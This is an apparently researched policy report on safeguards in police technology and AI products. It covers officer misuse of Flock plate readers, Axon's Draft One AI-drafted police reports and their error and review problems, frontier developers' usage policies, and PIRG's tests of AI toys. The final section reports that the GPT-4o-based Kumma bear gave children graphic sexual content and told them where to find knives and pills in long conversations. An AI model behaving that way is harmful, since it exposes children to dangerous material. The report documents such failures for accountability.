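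Flock left some safeguards optional. It cut the default period for storing plate data from 30 days to seven, but existing customers keep their current periods, and agencies can still store data for up to a year if an elected official or governing body approves. Storing data for less time limits what a dishonest officer can see, whatever reason the officer enters for the search. It protects less against an officer who searches every day, because that officer can save each result.

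### How rare misuse is

Flock and its supporters argue that misuse is rare. Flock Safety's *What Happens if a Law Enforcement Officer Misuses the Flock System?* (2026) makes this argument and puts the number of monthly active users at more than 140,000. David Ulevitch, a partner at one of Flock's investors, called the known cases "truly a nonissue". Fifty officers out of 140,000 users is about one in 2,800.

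The two numbers aren't quite comparable. Four of the 50 officers used other companies' systems, and the cases span several years, while the user count covers a single month. More than 140,000 people have had access over those years, so a better denominator would make the ratio even smaller.

The larger problem is that the ratio counts only the officers someone caught:

known cases = users × share who misuse the system × share of those who are caught.

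The ACLU (2026) objects that no one can tell from the known cases whether Flock and its auditing tools catch 95% of violators or 5%. The table applies both rates and one in between to the Post's count.

| Share of violators caught | Implied number of violators | Share of 140,000 users |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 95% | 53 | 0.04% |
| 25% | 200 | 0.14% |
| 5% | 1,000 | 0.7% |

A thousand officers tracking people they know would be a serious problem, even though more than 99% of users in the last row do nothing wrong. The problem is worse because a single officer can make so many searches. A grand jury in Lufkin, Texas, indicted an officer on 100 felony counts, and he allegedly searched more than 10,000 times for his former girlfriend and people she knew.

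Some evidence suggests that the true share is well above 0.04%. Departments that look closely sometimes find several cases at once. Albany, Georgia, fired five officers after Audit Assistance flagged their searches. *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026) reports that Savannah fired six employees, four of them officers, after an alert from the same tool. If Albany had 500 active users, a number invented for illustration, five violators would be 1% of them, or 28 times the national ratio. But departments that checked and found nothing mostly don't make the news, so these two may not be typical. A fair estimate would require outsiders to audit a random sample of departments.

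The number of known cases also rose quickly once people started looking. The Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), compiled by a law firm that is suing two cities over their cameras, listed 279 incidents by mid-October 2026. That total isn't directly comparable to the Post's because it includes camera errors, wrongful stops and unauthorised sharing. But dozens of the entries are cases of officer misuse that came to light in September alone. Several departments acted only after reporters contacted them. In Pinellas County, Florida, journalists noticed odd patterns in the sheriff's audit data, and a deputy was later arrested for allegedly searching 300 times for a woman he wanted to date.

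Langley argues that such cases show the logs working, because they let investigators prove what an officer did. That would have been much harder without the logs, but a log only deters officers who expect someone to read it. During its lawsuit against Norfolk, Virginia, the Institute for Justice found that three entries, "cj", "stolen" and "inv", accounted for nearly a third of 230,000 stated reasons. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la" without anyone noticing.

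### What happens when an officer lies

The ACLU's main objection to the case-number rule is that officers can enter something false. In June 2025, Flock introduced a filter to block searches for purposes that a state prohibits, such as abortion investigations in Illinois. According to the ACLU, officers soon found that the system accepted "investigation" or even "hehehe" as a reason. Flock later replaced the text box with a menu of acceptable reasons.

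Requiring a case number has the same weakness at the moment of the search. In the announcement, Langley does not say that the software will check whether the number is genuine or whether the plate is connected to that case. The Record's *Flock tightens privacy controls amid scandals over officer abuse* also found it unclear what would stop an officer from lying about the reason. Officers can bypass the requirement in an emergency, though Flock will flag each of these searches for review.

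A false case number is still easier to expose than a vague reason. An auditor can't disprove "investigation", but can open a case file and check whether the plate belongs there. One officer in Menasha, Wisconsin, admitted labelling searches for his girlfriend's car as "welfare" checks, according to a criminal complaint. If he had needed a case number, he would have had to invent one or take one from an unrelated case, and either would have left evidence. Jay Stanley, another ACLU analyst, supports the requirement and told the Post that it makes lying harder and detection easier if the department is run well enough to care about misuse.

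Audit Assistance should help detect officers who lie repeatedly. It looks for many searches of one plate and for bursts of searches at night. It also flags a plate that an officer has searched under several case numbers, according to *Flock tightens rules on police use of its license plate cameras* (Kantra, 2026). Flock plans to suspend a flagged user's access until an administrator has reviewed the searches. The Braselton chief's 600 searches fit the pattern well.

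A single search is much harder to catch. In San Jose, an officer looked up a woman who had accused his cousin of domestic violence, then told the cousin where she had been. An officer in that position might be able to enter the real number of the domestic violence case. One search under that number, made during a shift, would look like ordinary police work to the software, but it could endanger the woman as much as several hundred searches.

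No independent evaluator has measured how much misuse Audit Assistance misses or how many innocent searches it flags. Flock keeps the tool's criteria secret because, it says, publishing them would help officers avoid detection. That is reasonable, but an outside evaluator could test the tool without publishing the criteria, for instance by planting known examples of misuse among real searches and counting how many the tool flags. AI developers that monitor business customers for misuse have similar reasons for secrecy, and their monitoring needs similar tests.

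### When the administrator is the suspect

The alerts go to the department's own administrator, who in some towns is the police chief. If Braselton had used the tool, the chief might have received the warning about himself. In Creve Coeur, Illinois, the chief and his deputy resigned over allegations that they had used Flock to track the chief's former wife. The chief had allegedly told other officers to track her too. Prosecutors in Milwaukee charged an internal affairs detective who had been investigating a colleague's misuse of Flock and had allegedly misused it as well.

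Langley hopes that mayors, city managers or outside police agencies will supervise such departments more closely, but that would again be voluntary. Flock could instead require every department to name someone outside the police, such as the city manager or county attorney, to receive a copy of each alert. A town would need to find a suitable person, but they would not need technical skill to ask why the chief had searched for one car at 3 a.m.

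Basic account controls also matter. In Akron, Ohio, an officer was able to keep searching while on leave after a fatal shooting. Prosecutors in Indianapolis charged another officer who had allegedly used a colleague's log-in to look for his ex-wife more than 1,000 times. Since August 2026, Flock has required a second proof of identity at log-in, which makes borrowed passwords less useful. But an officer can still ask a colleague to run the search, as happened in Hall County, Georgia.

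### When the vendor overrides the operator

In other cases, departments wanted to restrict access to their data, but Flock's settings undermined those restrictions. Police in Mountain View, California, said early in 2026 that Flock had switched on a nationwide search setting without their permission or knowledge. KTVU reports that the city ended its contract after finding violations. In a letter to California agencies, Flock acknowledged that out-of-state sharing had occurred in some communities and that clearer guidance and stronger safeguards would have served its customers better.

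In a similar dispute in Illinois, the secretary of state's office announced in August 2025 that an audit had found Flock gave US border agents access to Illinois plate data, which the office said broke state law. Flock paused its pilot programme with federal agencies. The city of Evanston ordered the company to remove its cameras. Techdirt reports that Flock then reinstalled them, apparently without the city's authorisation, and kept them up until Evanston sent a legal demand for their removal.

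A local department can do little about a setting change it doesn't know about. It can check its logs, as Mountain View did, but by then other agencies have already seen the data. The Chicago suburb of Arlington Heights has tried to give Flock a financial reason to be careful. Its contract penalises Flock $22,000 to $70,000 for each unauthorised disclosure or access, according to The Marshall Project's *The Troubling Personal Side of Public Surveillance*. The clause covers Flock's handling of the data but not misuse by the suburb's own officers. A small town has less bargaining power than a large city, but it can copy the clause.

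Flock's central control can also protect people. After the company disabled its national search feature for every agency in California, no local department could turn it on by mistake. Departments don't always obey the law on their own. A Virginia state commission found in January 2026 that 20 agencies were giving plate data to police in other states and nine were giving federal agencies continuous access, although state law forbids both. A vendor that knows each state's law can block unlawful sharing for every customer at once, but the state then needs some way to check the vendor's settings.

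### State rules and their gaps

No federal law governs how police use plate readers. According to the Policing Project, 13 states require departments to audit their officers' searches. At least eight have made misuse a crime, including Georgia, where state investigators could charge the Braselton chief with it.

Elsewhere, prosecutors may have no suitable charge. Idaho's attorney general said he could not prosecute a former sheriff who had repeatedly searched for his wife's car, because the state does not treat misuse of plate readers as a separate crime. San Jose fired the officer who had helped his cousin, but prosecutors did not charge him. *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech* (Lartey, 2026) attributes the lack of charges in his case at least partly to California's law on unauthorised searches, which doesn't currently cover plate-reader data.

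Missouri's governor, Mike Kehoe, signed an executive order on license plate readers on 16 September 2026, and the state issued detailed rules two weeks later. Lartey reports that officers must state a legitimate purpose for each search, and that agencies must audit searches every month and delete records within 30 days unless the records relate to an active investigation. However, the order covers state agencies and state-funded local police but only encourages other local agencies to comply (Missouri Governor's Office, *Governor Kehoe Signs Executive Order Establishing Safeguards on Automated License Plate Readers*, 2026). Benchaabane's *Mo. Governor Unveils New Safeguards for Police License Plate Cameras* (2026) describes the detailed rules as recommendations. Kehoe has asked lawmakers to turn them into a law with serious penalties.

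Missouri's rules would also leave the monthly audits to the agencies. An agency could meet the requirement by having someone glance at a list of one-word reasons. In Joplin, an advocacy group that obtained the police department's logs said that 85% of searches had a one-word reason and under 3% referred to a criminal case. The audits would be more useful if agencies had to compare a random sample of searches with case files and send the results to someone outside the department.

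Wyoming lawmakers have considered a much stricter bill, which would require police to delete a record within three minutes unless the plate is relevant to an active investigation or a violation of the law. This would leave dishonest officers almost no records of past journeys to misuse. But it would also prevent detectives from looking up which cars were near a crime reported an hour later, and such searches are one of the main reasons police buy the cameras.

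### Cancelling the contract

Cities can also sanction a vendor by cancelling its contract or letting it lapse. The Institute for Justice (2026) counted 284 local governments that did this with plate-reader contracts between the start of 2025 and 22 October 2026. More than 80 of them did so in September and October 2026, after Flock had promised its mandatory safeguards. Most of the listed contracts were with Flock. If all 284 governments had been Flock customers, they would equal nearly 5% of the 6,000 communities it serves.

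Cities gave many reasons for dropping the cameras besides misuse by officers, including cost, vandalism and worries about federal access. State policy also contributed. Several Texas communities dropped their cameras after the governor stopped state funding for them, and some in Florida dropped theirs after the state banned them from land beside state roads. A state can influence local police quickly when it pays for their equipment, as it can with grants for body armor.

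Flock's customers can leave more easily than Axon's, because Flock stores most plate records for only weeks and a departing city has much less data to move. Each cancellation can also encourage others, because it makes the network less valuable to the remaining departments. Richmond, Virginia, decided not to renew its contract, partly because the cameras had become "less useful" after other local governments stopped using them.

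The threat of cancellation probably did more to change Flock's policy than privacy groups' earlier requests, but the Post's investigation came at the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate. Cancellation is a crude way to enforce a rule, however, because a city that leaves loses the cameras' benefits along with their risks, and its residents still pass cameras in neighbouring places. The city of Newburgh, New York, voted to end its contract, but the surrounding town of Newburgh, which has a separate government, kept its cameras. Some cities switch to a competitor, where Flock's mandatory safeguards don't apply. Denver moved to Axon, with new rules on how long to keep data and when to share it with federal authorities, but those rules apply only to Denver.

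## AI-drafted police reports: one language model behind many departments

Axon's Draft One software drafts police reports from body camera audio. Like Flock before August 2026, Axon leaves most of the product's safeguards to each department. Draft One uses a general-purpose language model that another company trained, so it resembles the business use of frontier AI more closely than a plate reader or a stun gun does.

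Axon announced the software in April 2024. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reported that 326 police agencies were piloting it. Most of the paper's authors work for Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to American police.

Errors in these reports can do serious harm. A police report is generally the only written record of an arrest or crash, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*. Prosecutors use it to decide on charges, and officers reread it before testifying months later. In *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, the legal scholar Andrew Ferguson warns that AI drafts could have too much influence on plea deals and sentences, especially for minor offences.

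### From the camera to the signed report

At launch, Draft One used a model from OpenAI. In *No Man's Hand* (2024), Adams, Barter and colleagues identify it as ChatGPT 4 and explain that Axon sends it a transcript with custom instructions. Kulkarni and colleagues write that the system can work with various language models, so Axon can replace one with another. A department can't tell from Axon's *Draft One User Guide*, dated 18 May 2026, which model writes its drafts or when Axon last changed it. The guide does show that Microsoft's cloud handles the optional dictation feature, because officers' computers must connect to Microsoft's speech service.

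Suppose an officer stops a driver for speeding near a school, as in a sample draft Axon has published. When the officer stops recording, the camera uploads the audio to Axon's evidence service, which transcribes it. Five minutes later, the officer can open Draft One and select the recording. They then enter the type of incident, the severity of any charge and whether there was an arrest, and choose a length between about 200 and 800 words. The software suggests details that the transcript may lack, which the officer can type or dictate. The model then writes the draft.

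The draft has a bracketed placeholder wherever information is missing. One in the sample marks where the officer should explain how they measured the driver's speed. The officer fills these in, corrects the rest and signs a statement that the report is accurate. Departments with Axon's records system submit the report there, while others paste the text into a different company's system. Either way, a supervisor normally reviews the report.

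Draft One uses a recording's audio but not its video. Axon therefore advises officers to describe aloud what they see and to repeat what people say in noisy places. Background sound can still end up in the draft. According to Techdirt, an AI-written report in Heber City, Utah, stated that an officer had turned into a frog, because the film *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background.

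Other errors are more believable than that one. In 2025, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University produced police reports with three kinds of generative AI. In one assault case, they entered that the victim had not gone to a medical facility, without giving a reason. The resulting report stated that the victim had refused to go. EFF similarly worries that when a suspect says "yeah" to show that he is listening, a model might record it as agreement or even a confession.

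### Which safeguards a department can switch off

The user guide describes several protections against such errors. Axon imposes only the first two in the table on every department.

| Safeguard | Status in May 2026 | What the department can change |
|---|---|---|
| Officer signs a statement that the report is accurate | Fixed | The wording |
| Officer must deal with every placeholder | Fixed | Nothing |
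| No drafts for felonies or arrests | On by default | Remove the block, or block other types of incident |
| Officers can use only recordings assigned to them | On by default | Allow any recording they have permission to access |
| Software plants absurd errors that officers must remove | Optional | Whether to use it |
| Officer must change a minimum share of the words | Optional | Set it at 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, and choose whether to block the report or only warn the officer |
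| Report discloses the use of AI | Optional | Whether to insert the notice, and its wording |
| Axon's system keeps the original AI draft | Off by default | Whether to keep it, and when to delete it |

Even the signature requirement has a gap, because officers who use another company's records system can copy up to half of a draft, in pieces of 250 characters, before they have to sign.

The default block on felonies and arrests keeps Draft One out of the most serious cases unless a department changes the setting. But the block relies on how the officer describes the incident. If the software blocks a report, the officer can enter a different incident type and try again. Axon's audit log records both attempts, but someone has to read the log to notice them. The default also makes Draft One more likely to be used for the minor offences that worry Ferguson, where a defendant may plead guilty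 before anyone has examined the report closely.

The planted errors are absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of highly trained squirrels. They show whether an officer has looked at the text, but someone skimming for absurd sentences could easily miss a wrong name. The Federation of American Scientists suggests planting the kinds of mistakes that AI tends to make and counting how many of them officers correct. That would be a better test, and the software could still hold back any report in which a planted mistake remained.

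The minimum-edit rule is also easier to satisfy than it looks, because deleting words, moving them, and replacing placeholders all count as changes. Axon's sample draft has about 185 words, not counting its seven placeholders. An officer who filled each placeholder with three words would add 21 words, or roughly a tenth of the draft, without questioning anything the model had written. A 40% threshold would require more work, but it would also make officers with accurate drafts rewrite good sentences.

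The software's safeguards can also fail. EFF found that Axon had told police in Frederick, Colorado, about a bug that let officers bypass them on at least three occasions.

### What departments chose

In spring 2025, EFF sent public records requests to dozens of agencies it believed were using Draft One. The replies show that agencies had set up the same product in different ways.

The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, allowed Draft One only for incidents without a criminal charge and required officers to disclose its use at the end of each report. Lake Havasu City, Arizona, and Campbell, California, also required a disclosure. Frederick first had the notice inserted automatically and then turned it off. Lafayette, Indiana, one of the customers Axon promoted most, did not require disclosure.

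This setting determined whether a department could find its own AI-assisted reports. Palm Beach County searched for the words "Draft One" and found more than 3,000 reports from about four months. Lafayette replied that it could not make a list. Frederick had the same problem after it turned the notice off, and asked Axon for help. Axon was already tracking which of the department's reports used the software, so it sent a spreadsheet.

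Axon has since closed part of this gap. Administrators can now run a department-wide report that shows who used Draft One and how often, but not whether the police reports were accurate.

To find that out, somebody has to compare reports with recordings. Police in Boulder, Colorado, tried a monthly audit like this, and Oklahoma City compared AI-assisted reports with ones officers wrote themselves. Small departments would struggle to learn much this way. If an auditor checks 30 randomly chosen reports and finds no serious errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 10%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 reports without a serious error, and a department with eight officers might need a long time to produce that many. A state agency could pool samples from many small departments.

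Some departments don't want that kind of attention. After a journalist asked for AI-written reports, an administrator in Frederick wrote to Axon: "We love having new toys until the public gets wind of them."

### Time saved, and time that officers thought they saved

Axon's launch publicity quoted an officer who said that colleagues testing Draft One spent 82% less time on reports. According to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*, the figure came from Fort Collins, Colorado, and was based on officers' own estimates. Kulkarni and colleagues report a smaller average saving of 22 minutes per report, or 42% of the usual time, which also came from users.

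Adams and colleagues tested the claim in Manchester, New Hampshire. They randomly assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One and 43 to write as usual, then measured the time between opening and submitting each of 755 reports. They had registered their plan in advance and had no funding for the study. One of them, Matthew Barter, worked for the Manchester police.

The researchers found no significant time saving. In the main analysis, reports with AI took about 30 minutes less, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 107 minutes less to 48 minutes more. The estimate is imprecise because officers left a few reports open for a very long time. The researchers had planned for a standard deviation, a measure of how much times vary, of about 47 minutes, but in the trial it was more than ten times that.

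The trial's other analyses are more informative. One used the logarithm of the time, which reduces the influence of extreme values, and estimated that AI reduced the time by 2%, with an interval from about 20% less to 20% more. Another, limited to reports that took under four hours, estimated that AI added two minutes, with an interval from 6 minutes saved to 10 minutes added. These results don't rule out a small benefit, but they don't fit a reduction of 82%, or even 42%.

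A likely reason is that the narrative is only part of a police report. Officers must also enter details of each person, weapon or piece of property, and drafting the narrative faster doesn't shorten that work. Many officers also already use templates for common offences.

*Writing at the speed of hype* (Boehme, Adams and colleagues, 2025) found that 48% of the officers who had used Draft One said in a survey after the trial that it saved them time. Some may have been right about their own reports, but the survey shows why a police chief can't judge the software by asking officers whether it is faster. Adams made this point in a podcast, RTI International's *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), and added that more agencies had since reached the same result as Manchester.

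A single trial in a city of about 115,000 people is a narrow basis for decisions elsewhere. The participants had volunteered, and each shift got a new commander as the study began. Language models have also improved greatly since spring 2024, and newer versions of Draft One may need less correction. But each department still has to measure for itself how long reports take, because that depends on more than the model's ability. Adams's summary of other research, quoted by the ACLU, includes a study in which a different AI tool added 18.5 minutes per incident.

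### What human reviewers catch

Axon argues that human review works because an officer corrects the draft and a supervisor checks the result. Several experiments suggest that people miss many errors at both steps.

In 2026, Adams and his colleagues asked 92 police supervisors to judge 80 reports from a randomised trial, apparently the one in Manchester. Officers had used Draft One for 20 of the reports, but the supervisors were not told which. The supervisors had an average of 22 years' experience of approving reports, and together they made 354 assessments.

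Overall quality did not clearly differ between AI-assisted reports and the others, but the supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports lower for accuracy. The estimated effect would move a report from the 50th to the 36th percentile. The supervisors still approved about 22% of reports in each group, a rate similar to earlier estimates of how often supervisors accept a report on the first attempt. They identified which reports involved AI no better than chance.

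The supervisors rejected nearly four in five reports, so they were not rubber-stamping them, but their approval decisions did not reflect the difference in accuracy they had noticed. The ACLU takes the ratings as a sign that experienced managers aren't fooled by polished AI prose, while the approvals suggest the opposite. A department can rely on supervisors to stop less accurate drafts only if their doubts affect which reports they send back.

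Neither result is very firm. The supervisors rated six aspects of each report, and the accuracy result, with a p-value of 0.038, would not be significant after a standard correction for testing six things at once. All six ratings were lower for AI-assisted reports, but one person's ratings of the same report tend to be correlated, so this is weaker evidence than six independent results would be. The accuracy rating also measures how accurate a report seemed to a supervisor, not how many false statements it contained. The approval figures are imprecise too. If the supervisors spread their assessments evenly, only about 88 concerned AI-assisted reports, and the study could have missed a real gap of ten percentage points.

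Axon's own blind study, *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives*, was more favorable to Draft One. In it, 24 outside experts rated 59 reports of each kind on a scale from 1 to 5. Draft One reports scored higher for terminology (4.20 against 3.97) and coherence (4.05 against 3.75). The two kinds scored about the same for completeness, neutrality and objectivity. Axon did not ask the experts to rate accuracy. It also took the reports from existing files instead of assigning the software at random, so officers who chose to use Draft One may have been better or worse writers to begin with.

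The two studies can both be right. A language model can write coherent sentences about events that did not happen, or leave out events that did. Adams and colleagues also found that AI-assisted reports used longer words and were harder to read. In Manchester, supervisors who had not taken part in a blind comparison thought Draft One had noticeably improved reports. Fluent writing may have impressed them, though they may also have seen real improvements in grammar and detail.

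The Carnegie Mellon team tested the earlier step, in which an officer corrects a draft, by giving experienced officers reports with invented details, omissions and events in the wrong order. The officers missed many of the problems, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. This was a university exercise and the officers had no training in editing AI text, so trained officers might do better with their own cases.

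An officer who was present can check the draft against memory, but the draft can alter that memory. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, studied this with 432 people, who first read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident. The same team's conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), states that errors in an AI report can distort what people remember. Actively reviewing the report gave only partial protection.

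Writing also helps people remember. On the RTI podcast, Adams and the former deputy police chief Christian Quinn argued that an officer who has only reviewed a draft will recall less when a case reaches court a year later. Quinn's worst case is an officer who says under cross-examination that the AI wrote the report. Adams recommends that officers write or dictate their own account first, let the model tidy it, and then edit every sentence. Draft One allows this if the department has turned on a setting that lets officers add notes before the model writes the draft, but any officer can skip that step.

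### How a California law changed the product

Until late 2025, Draft One did not keep its drafts, so nobody could check afterwards what the model had written. When an officer using another company's records system closed the browser tab, the original disappeared, and the final report did not show which sentences came from the AI. EFF published these findings in July 2025 and quoted an Axon product manager who said this was "by design", because the company did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors.

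The missing draft could be valuable evidence. If a report contains a false statement, the original draft would show whether the model or the officer introduced it, and whether the officer changed anything. The Massachusetts breath-test scandal came to light through records that the state laboratory had withheld but kept, whereas Draft One did not save the original drafts.

California's legislature was then considering SB 524, a bill sponsored by the state's public defenders. Associations of police chiefs and officers opposed it (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 524*, 2025). It became law on 10 October 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB524*, 2025) and took effect on 1 January 2026.

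The law, now section 13663 of the California Penal Code, applies to any report that AI drafts in full or in part. The report must name the AI program, carry a prescribed notice and include the officer's signed statement that the facts are true. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the final report. It must also keep an audit trail that identifies any footage involved and the person who used the AI. Vendors may not sell or share the information that police give them, though they may use it to fix and improve their systems.

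Axon scheduled a feature for December 2025 that lets departments keep original drafts, and it attributes the change to new legislation in its guide. The company had defended the old design in its sales material, but it offered an alternative within about two months of the law passing. Departments had been free to ask for this before, but now California agencies could not legally use Draft One without it.

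The law achieved this without ordering Axon to build anything. An earlier version of the bill would have required the AI program itself to maintain the audit trail. The final version requires the agency to maintain it and to keep drafts. A small police department can't rewrite Axon's software, but it can stop buying it. Hundreds of California departments with the same legal problem have far more influence together than any one of them has alone.

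The drawback of placing the duty on the agency is that each agency must get the settings right. Axon leaves draft retention off by default so that the software doesn't store drafts before a department has updated its policies, so a California department must turn it on. A second setting deletes each draft when the department deletes the related video. If the department keeps reports longer than videos, using that setting would break the law. Axon warns departments about the mismatch in its guide, but it could lock both settings for customers in California, much as Flock disabled its national search feature there.

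The new feature is available to police throughout the United States, so California's law gave departments in other states a choice they had lacked, though defendants in those states gained no right under it to expect that the draft exists.

Some evidence is still lost. Axon keeps the model's original text and the department keeps the final report, but no one keeps the versions in between. Axon also does not store the notes that an officer types or dictates before the model writes the draft, and the audit log shows only that the officer provided notes. Those notes may be the best record of what the officer remembered before seeing the AI's account.

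Utah passed an earlier, less demanding law. *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in force since 7 May 2025, requires every police agency to have a policy on generative AI. A report must disclose any use of AI, and its author must certify that they have checked the report. The law does not require agencies to keep drafts. The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) reported that the bill had revealed a rift between Utah police departments over the technology.

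In 2026 the same senator, Stephanie Pitcher, proposed that agencies publish their settings. Her *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) listed four kinds of settings that closely match Draft One's: minimum edits, AI disclosures, planted errors and limits on the types of crime. Agencies would have had to state which they required, left off or let employees bypass. Residents and defence lawyers could then have compared departments without filing records requests, though the bill would not have made any of the safeguards compulsory. The Senate passed it 28–0 in February. The House had not passed it when the Senate filed it away on 6 March, according to FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026).

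A growing number of states regulate how police use AI, but their laws cover different things. A review by CNA (2026), a research organisation, compares four early adopters: California, Texas, Colorado and Utah. It describes California's approach as targeted at AI-assisted reports, while Texas has emphasised transparency and due process.

### Prosecutors who refuse the reports

Prosecutors can act without waiting for a legislature. In King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, the prosecuting attorney's office told police it would not accept any narrative written with the help of AI. Its memo described an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. An officer who certifies such a report has signed a false statement, and defence lawyers can raise it whenever the officer testifies in later cases.

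The office left open the possibility of accepting such reports later, saying it hoped they would become reliable in the near future. Until then, its refusal in effect sets a minimum standard that every police department in the county must meet, since none of them can bring a criminal case to court alone. Unlike many small police departments, a prosecutor's office also has lawyers who know how a small error can damage a case.

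Elsewhere, police often bring in prosecutors too late. Quinn said that prosecutors in most states have to deal with whatever tools police have already adopted. The district attorney in Santa Clara County, California, had suggested that reports disclose the use of Draft One, but Campbell's police started using the software before Axon had finished the disclosure feature.

Prosecutors are also a partial check because they see only some reports. Many of the reports EFF obtained from Palm Beach County concerned mental health calls or domestic disputes in which nobody was charged. These reports may never reach a prosecutor, but police may consult them the next time they visit the same home.

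A refusal is also hard to enforce. If experienced supervisors can't recognise an AI-assisted report, prosecutors probably can't either. They must rely on officers' honesty or ask for the department's Draft One logs, which cover only Axon's product. According to the Federation of American Scientists, some officers already use public chatbots for reports, and a judge suggested that one immigration agent's use of ChatGPT might explain inaccuracies in the agent's reports. An officer who uses a public chatbot avoids every safeguard that Axon and the department have set up, and the only record of the draft may be with the chatbot's developer.

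## Frontier model developers and their business customers

When Axon built Draft One on an OpenAI model, it had to accept OpenAI's rules for business customers. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish usage policies, train their models to refuse certain requests, monitor for misuse, and can cut off customers. These controls apply to every customer at once, as Flock's settings do. But a developer usually knows much less about its customers' work than Flock knows about a police search.

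### What customers agree to

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers everyone who uses its Claude models, including businesses that access them through a cloud company or reseller. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, an unofficial tracker of such documents.

The policy bans some uses outright, such as developing weapons or spreading malware. It also bans using Claude to make or suggest decisions about whom to investigate, arrest, charge or sentence, or for face recognition, predictive policing or tracking people without their consent. Police may still use it for legal research. The policy does not mention police reports, so a vendor would have to judge whether a draft that prosecutors will rely on "suggests" a decision to charge someone.

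Other uses are legal but risky enough to carry extra conditions. They include decisions about credit, insurance, housing, jobs, medical treatment and public benefits. A qualified person with the authority to change the model's recommendation must review it before anyone acts on it, and the person affected must know that AI was involved. A customer may skip the review for some wholly favourable decisions, such as paying an insurance claim. If Claude controls dangerous machinery, someone must be able to stop it at any time, and limits on speed or force must work independently of the model.

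In a 2025 update, Anthropic applied these conditions only to outputs that reached consumers and excluded dealings between businesses. The current list also covers decisions inside an organisation, such as ranking job applicants or setting workers' shifts.

Anthropic monitors use of its models and may warn a customer that seems to break the rules, slow or suspend its access, or ban it. It also blocks some outputs in real time. Customers with a legitimate need, such as security researchers, can apply to a verification programme that loosens these blocks. In 2025, OpenAI began asking some business customers to verify their identity with government ID before they can use certain advanced models.

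Monitoring works best when the violation appears in the text. If an employer's software uses Claude to rank 200 job applicants, Anthropic may be able to recognise the request, but it can't see whether a recruiter reviewed the ranking before rejecting anyone.

### What customers can change in the model

A business shapes a model's behaviour mainly through a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. In its constitution, a 2026 document on how Claude should act and why, Anthropic compares a business customer to a fairly trusted employer. Claude should follow an instruction that plausibly has a legitimate business reason, even if the customer doesn't give one. An airline can limit Claude to questions about flights, and a games company can give it a different name and personality. Claude should give the customer less benefit of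 the doubt when an instruction could do more harm.

Customers can't turn Claude against the people who use their products. Whatever the system prompt contains, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, give basic safety information when a life is at risk, and never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. A few limits are absolute, including the ban on helping to make weapons that could kill large numbers of people.

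OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, ranks instructions in a "chain of command". OpenAI's own rules come first, then the business customer's instructions, then the user's. Customers can change many defaults, such as the model's tone, but not the rules at the top. (OpenAI calls these customers "developers", which can make its statements confusing.)

Developers can fix a model's behaviour less reliably than they can fix the behaviour of ordinary software. Draft One can block a report until the officer has dealt with every placeholder, whereas training a model to refuse a request only makes refusal very likely. The model also depends on the customer for context. If a toymaker doesn't mention in the system prompt that the user is a child, the model may have to infer this from the conversation.

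Developers also offer customers optional protections. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026) describes ready-made instructions on subjects such as graphic violence, sexual content and dangerous challenges. OpenAI presented the instructions as a starting point, not a guarantee of safety.

The table sorts these measures into mandatory minimums, optional safeguards and written promises. A written promise is a duty that the customer accepts but that nothing in the model can enforce.

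| Measure | Kind | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals trained into the model | Mandatory minimum | They sometimes fail |
| Real-time blocking of dangerous outputs | Mandatory minimum, with exceptions for verified customers | Covers only selected subjects |
| Monitoring and suspension | Mandatory minimum | The developer must recognise both the misuse and the customer |
| Ready-made teen safety instructions | Optional safeguard | Careless customers may not use them |
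| Human review of high-risk decisions | Written promise | The developer rarely sees whether it happens |
| Telling people that AI was involved | Written promise | The notice appears in the customer's product, outside the developer's view |
| Making a children's product suitable for children | Written promise | Someone has to test the finished product |

### The FoloToy teddy bear

Kumma is a $99 talking teddy bear made by the Singapore company FoloToy. In 2025 it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, though owners could choose another model on a website. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, bought Kumma and three other AI toys, one of which never worked well enough to test. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) published the results in *Trouble in Toyland 2025* on 13 November.

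In short conversations, all three working toys tended to dodge questions about sex, drugs and violence, although Kumma often gave some information first. The researchers then talked to the toys for ten minutes to an hour. Kumma, running on GPT-4o, described sexual practices in detail and brought up ones the researchers had not mentioned. It also gave likely places to find knives, pills and matches. Its step-by-step instructions for lighting a match came from a different model, Mistral Large, whose French developer has its own rules and monitoring.

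OpenAI's policies required business customers to "keep minors safe" and not to expose them to graphic sexual, violent or self-harm content. OpenAI barred children under 13 from using ChatGPT but let toymakers use the same technology in products for them. It offered tools for detecting harmful content, though Murray and colleagues could not establish whether toymakers had to use them. The toymaker FoloToy was therefore responsible for adapting a model designed for adults so that it was suitable for small children.

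The other toys show that a toymaker's design matters. Miko 3, a small robot, usually did not retain earlier questions, so a conversation could not drift towards sex. Grok, a stuffed rocket made by Curio, stayed within its limits even in long conversations. PIRG did not know exactly which models these toys used, so better models may explain part of the difference.

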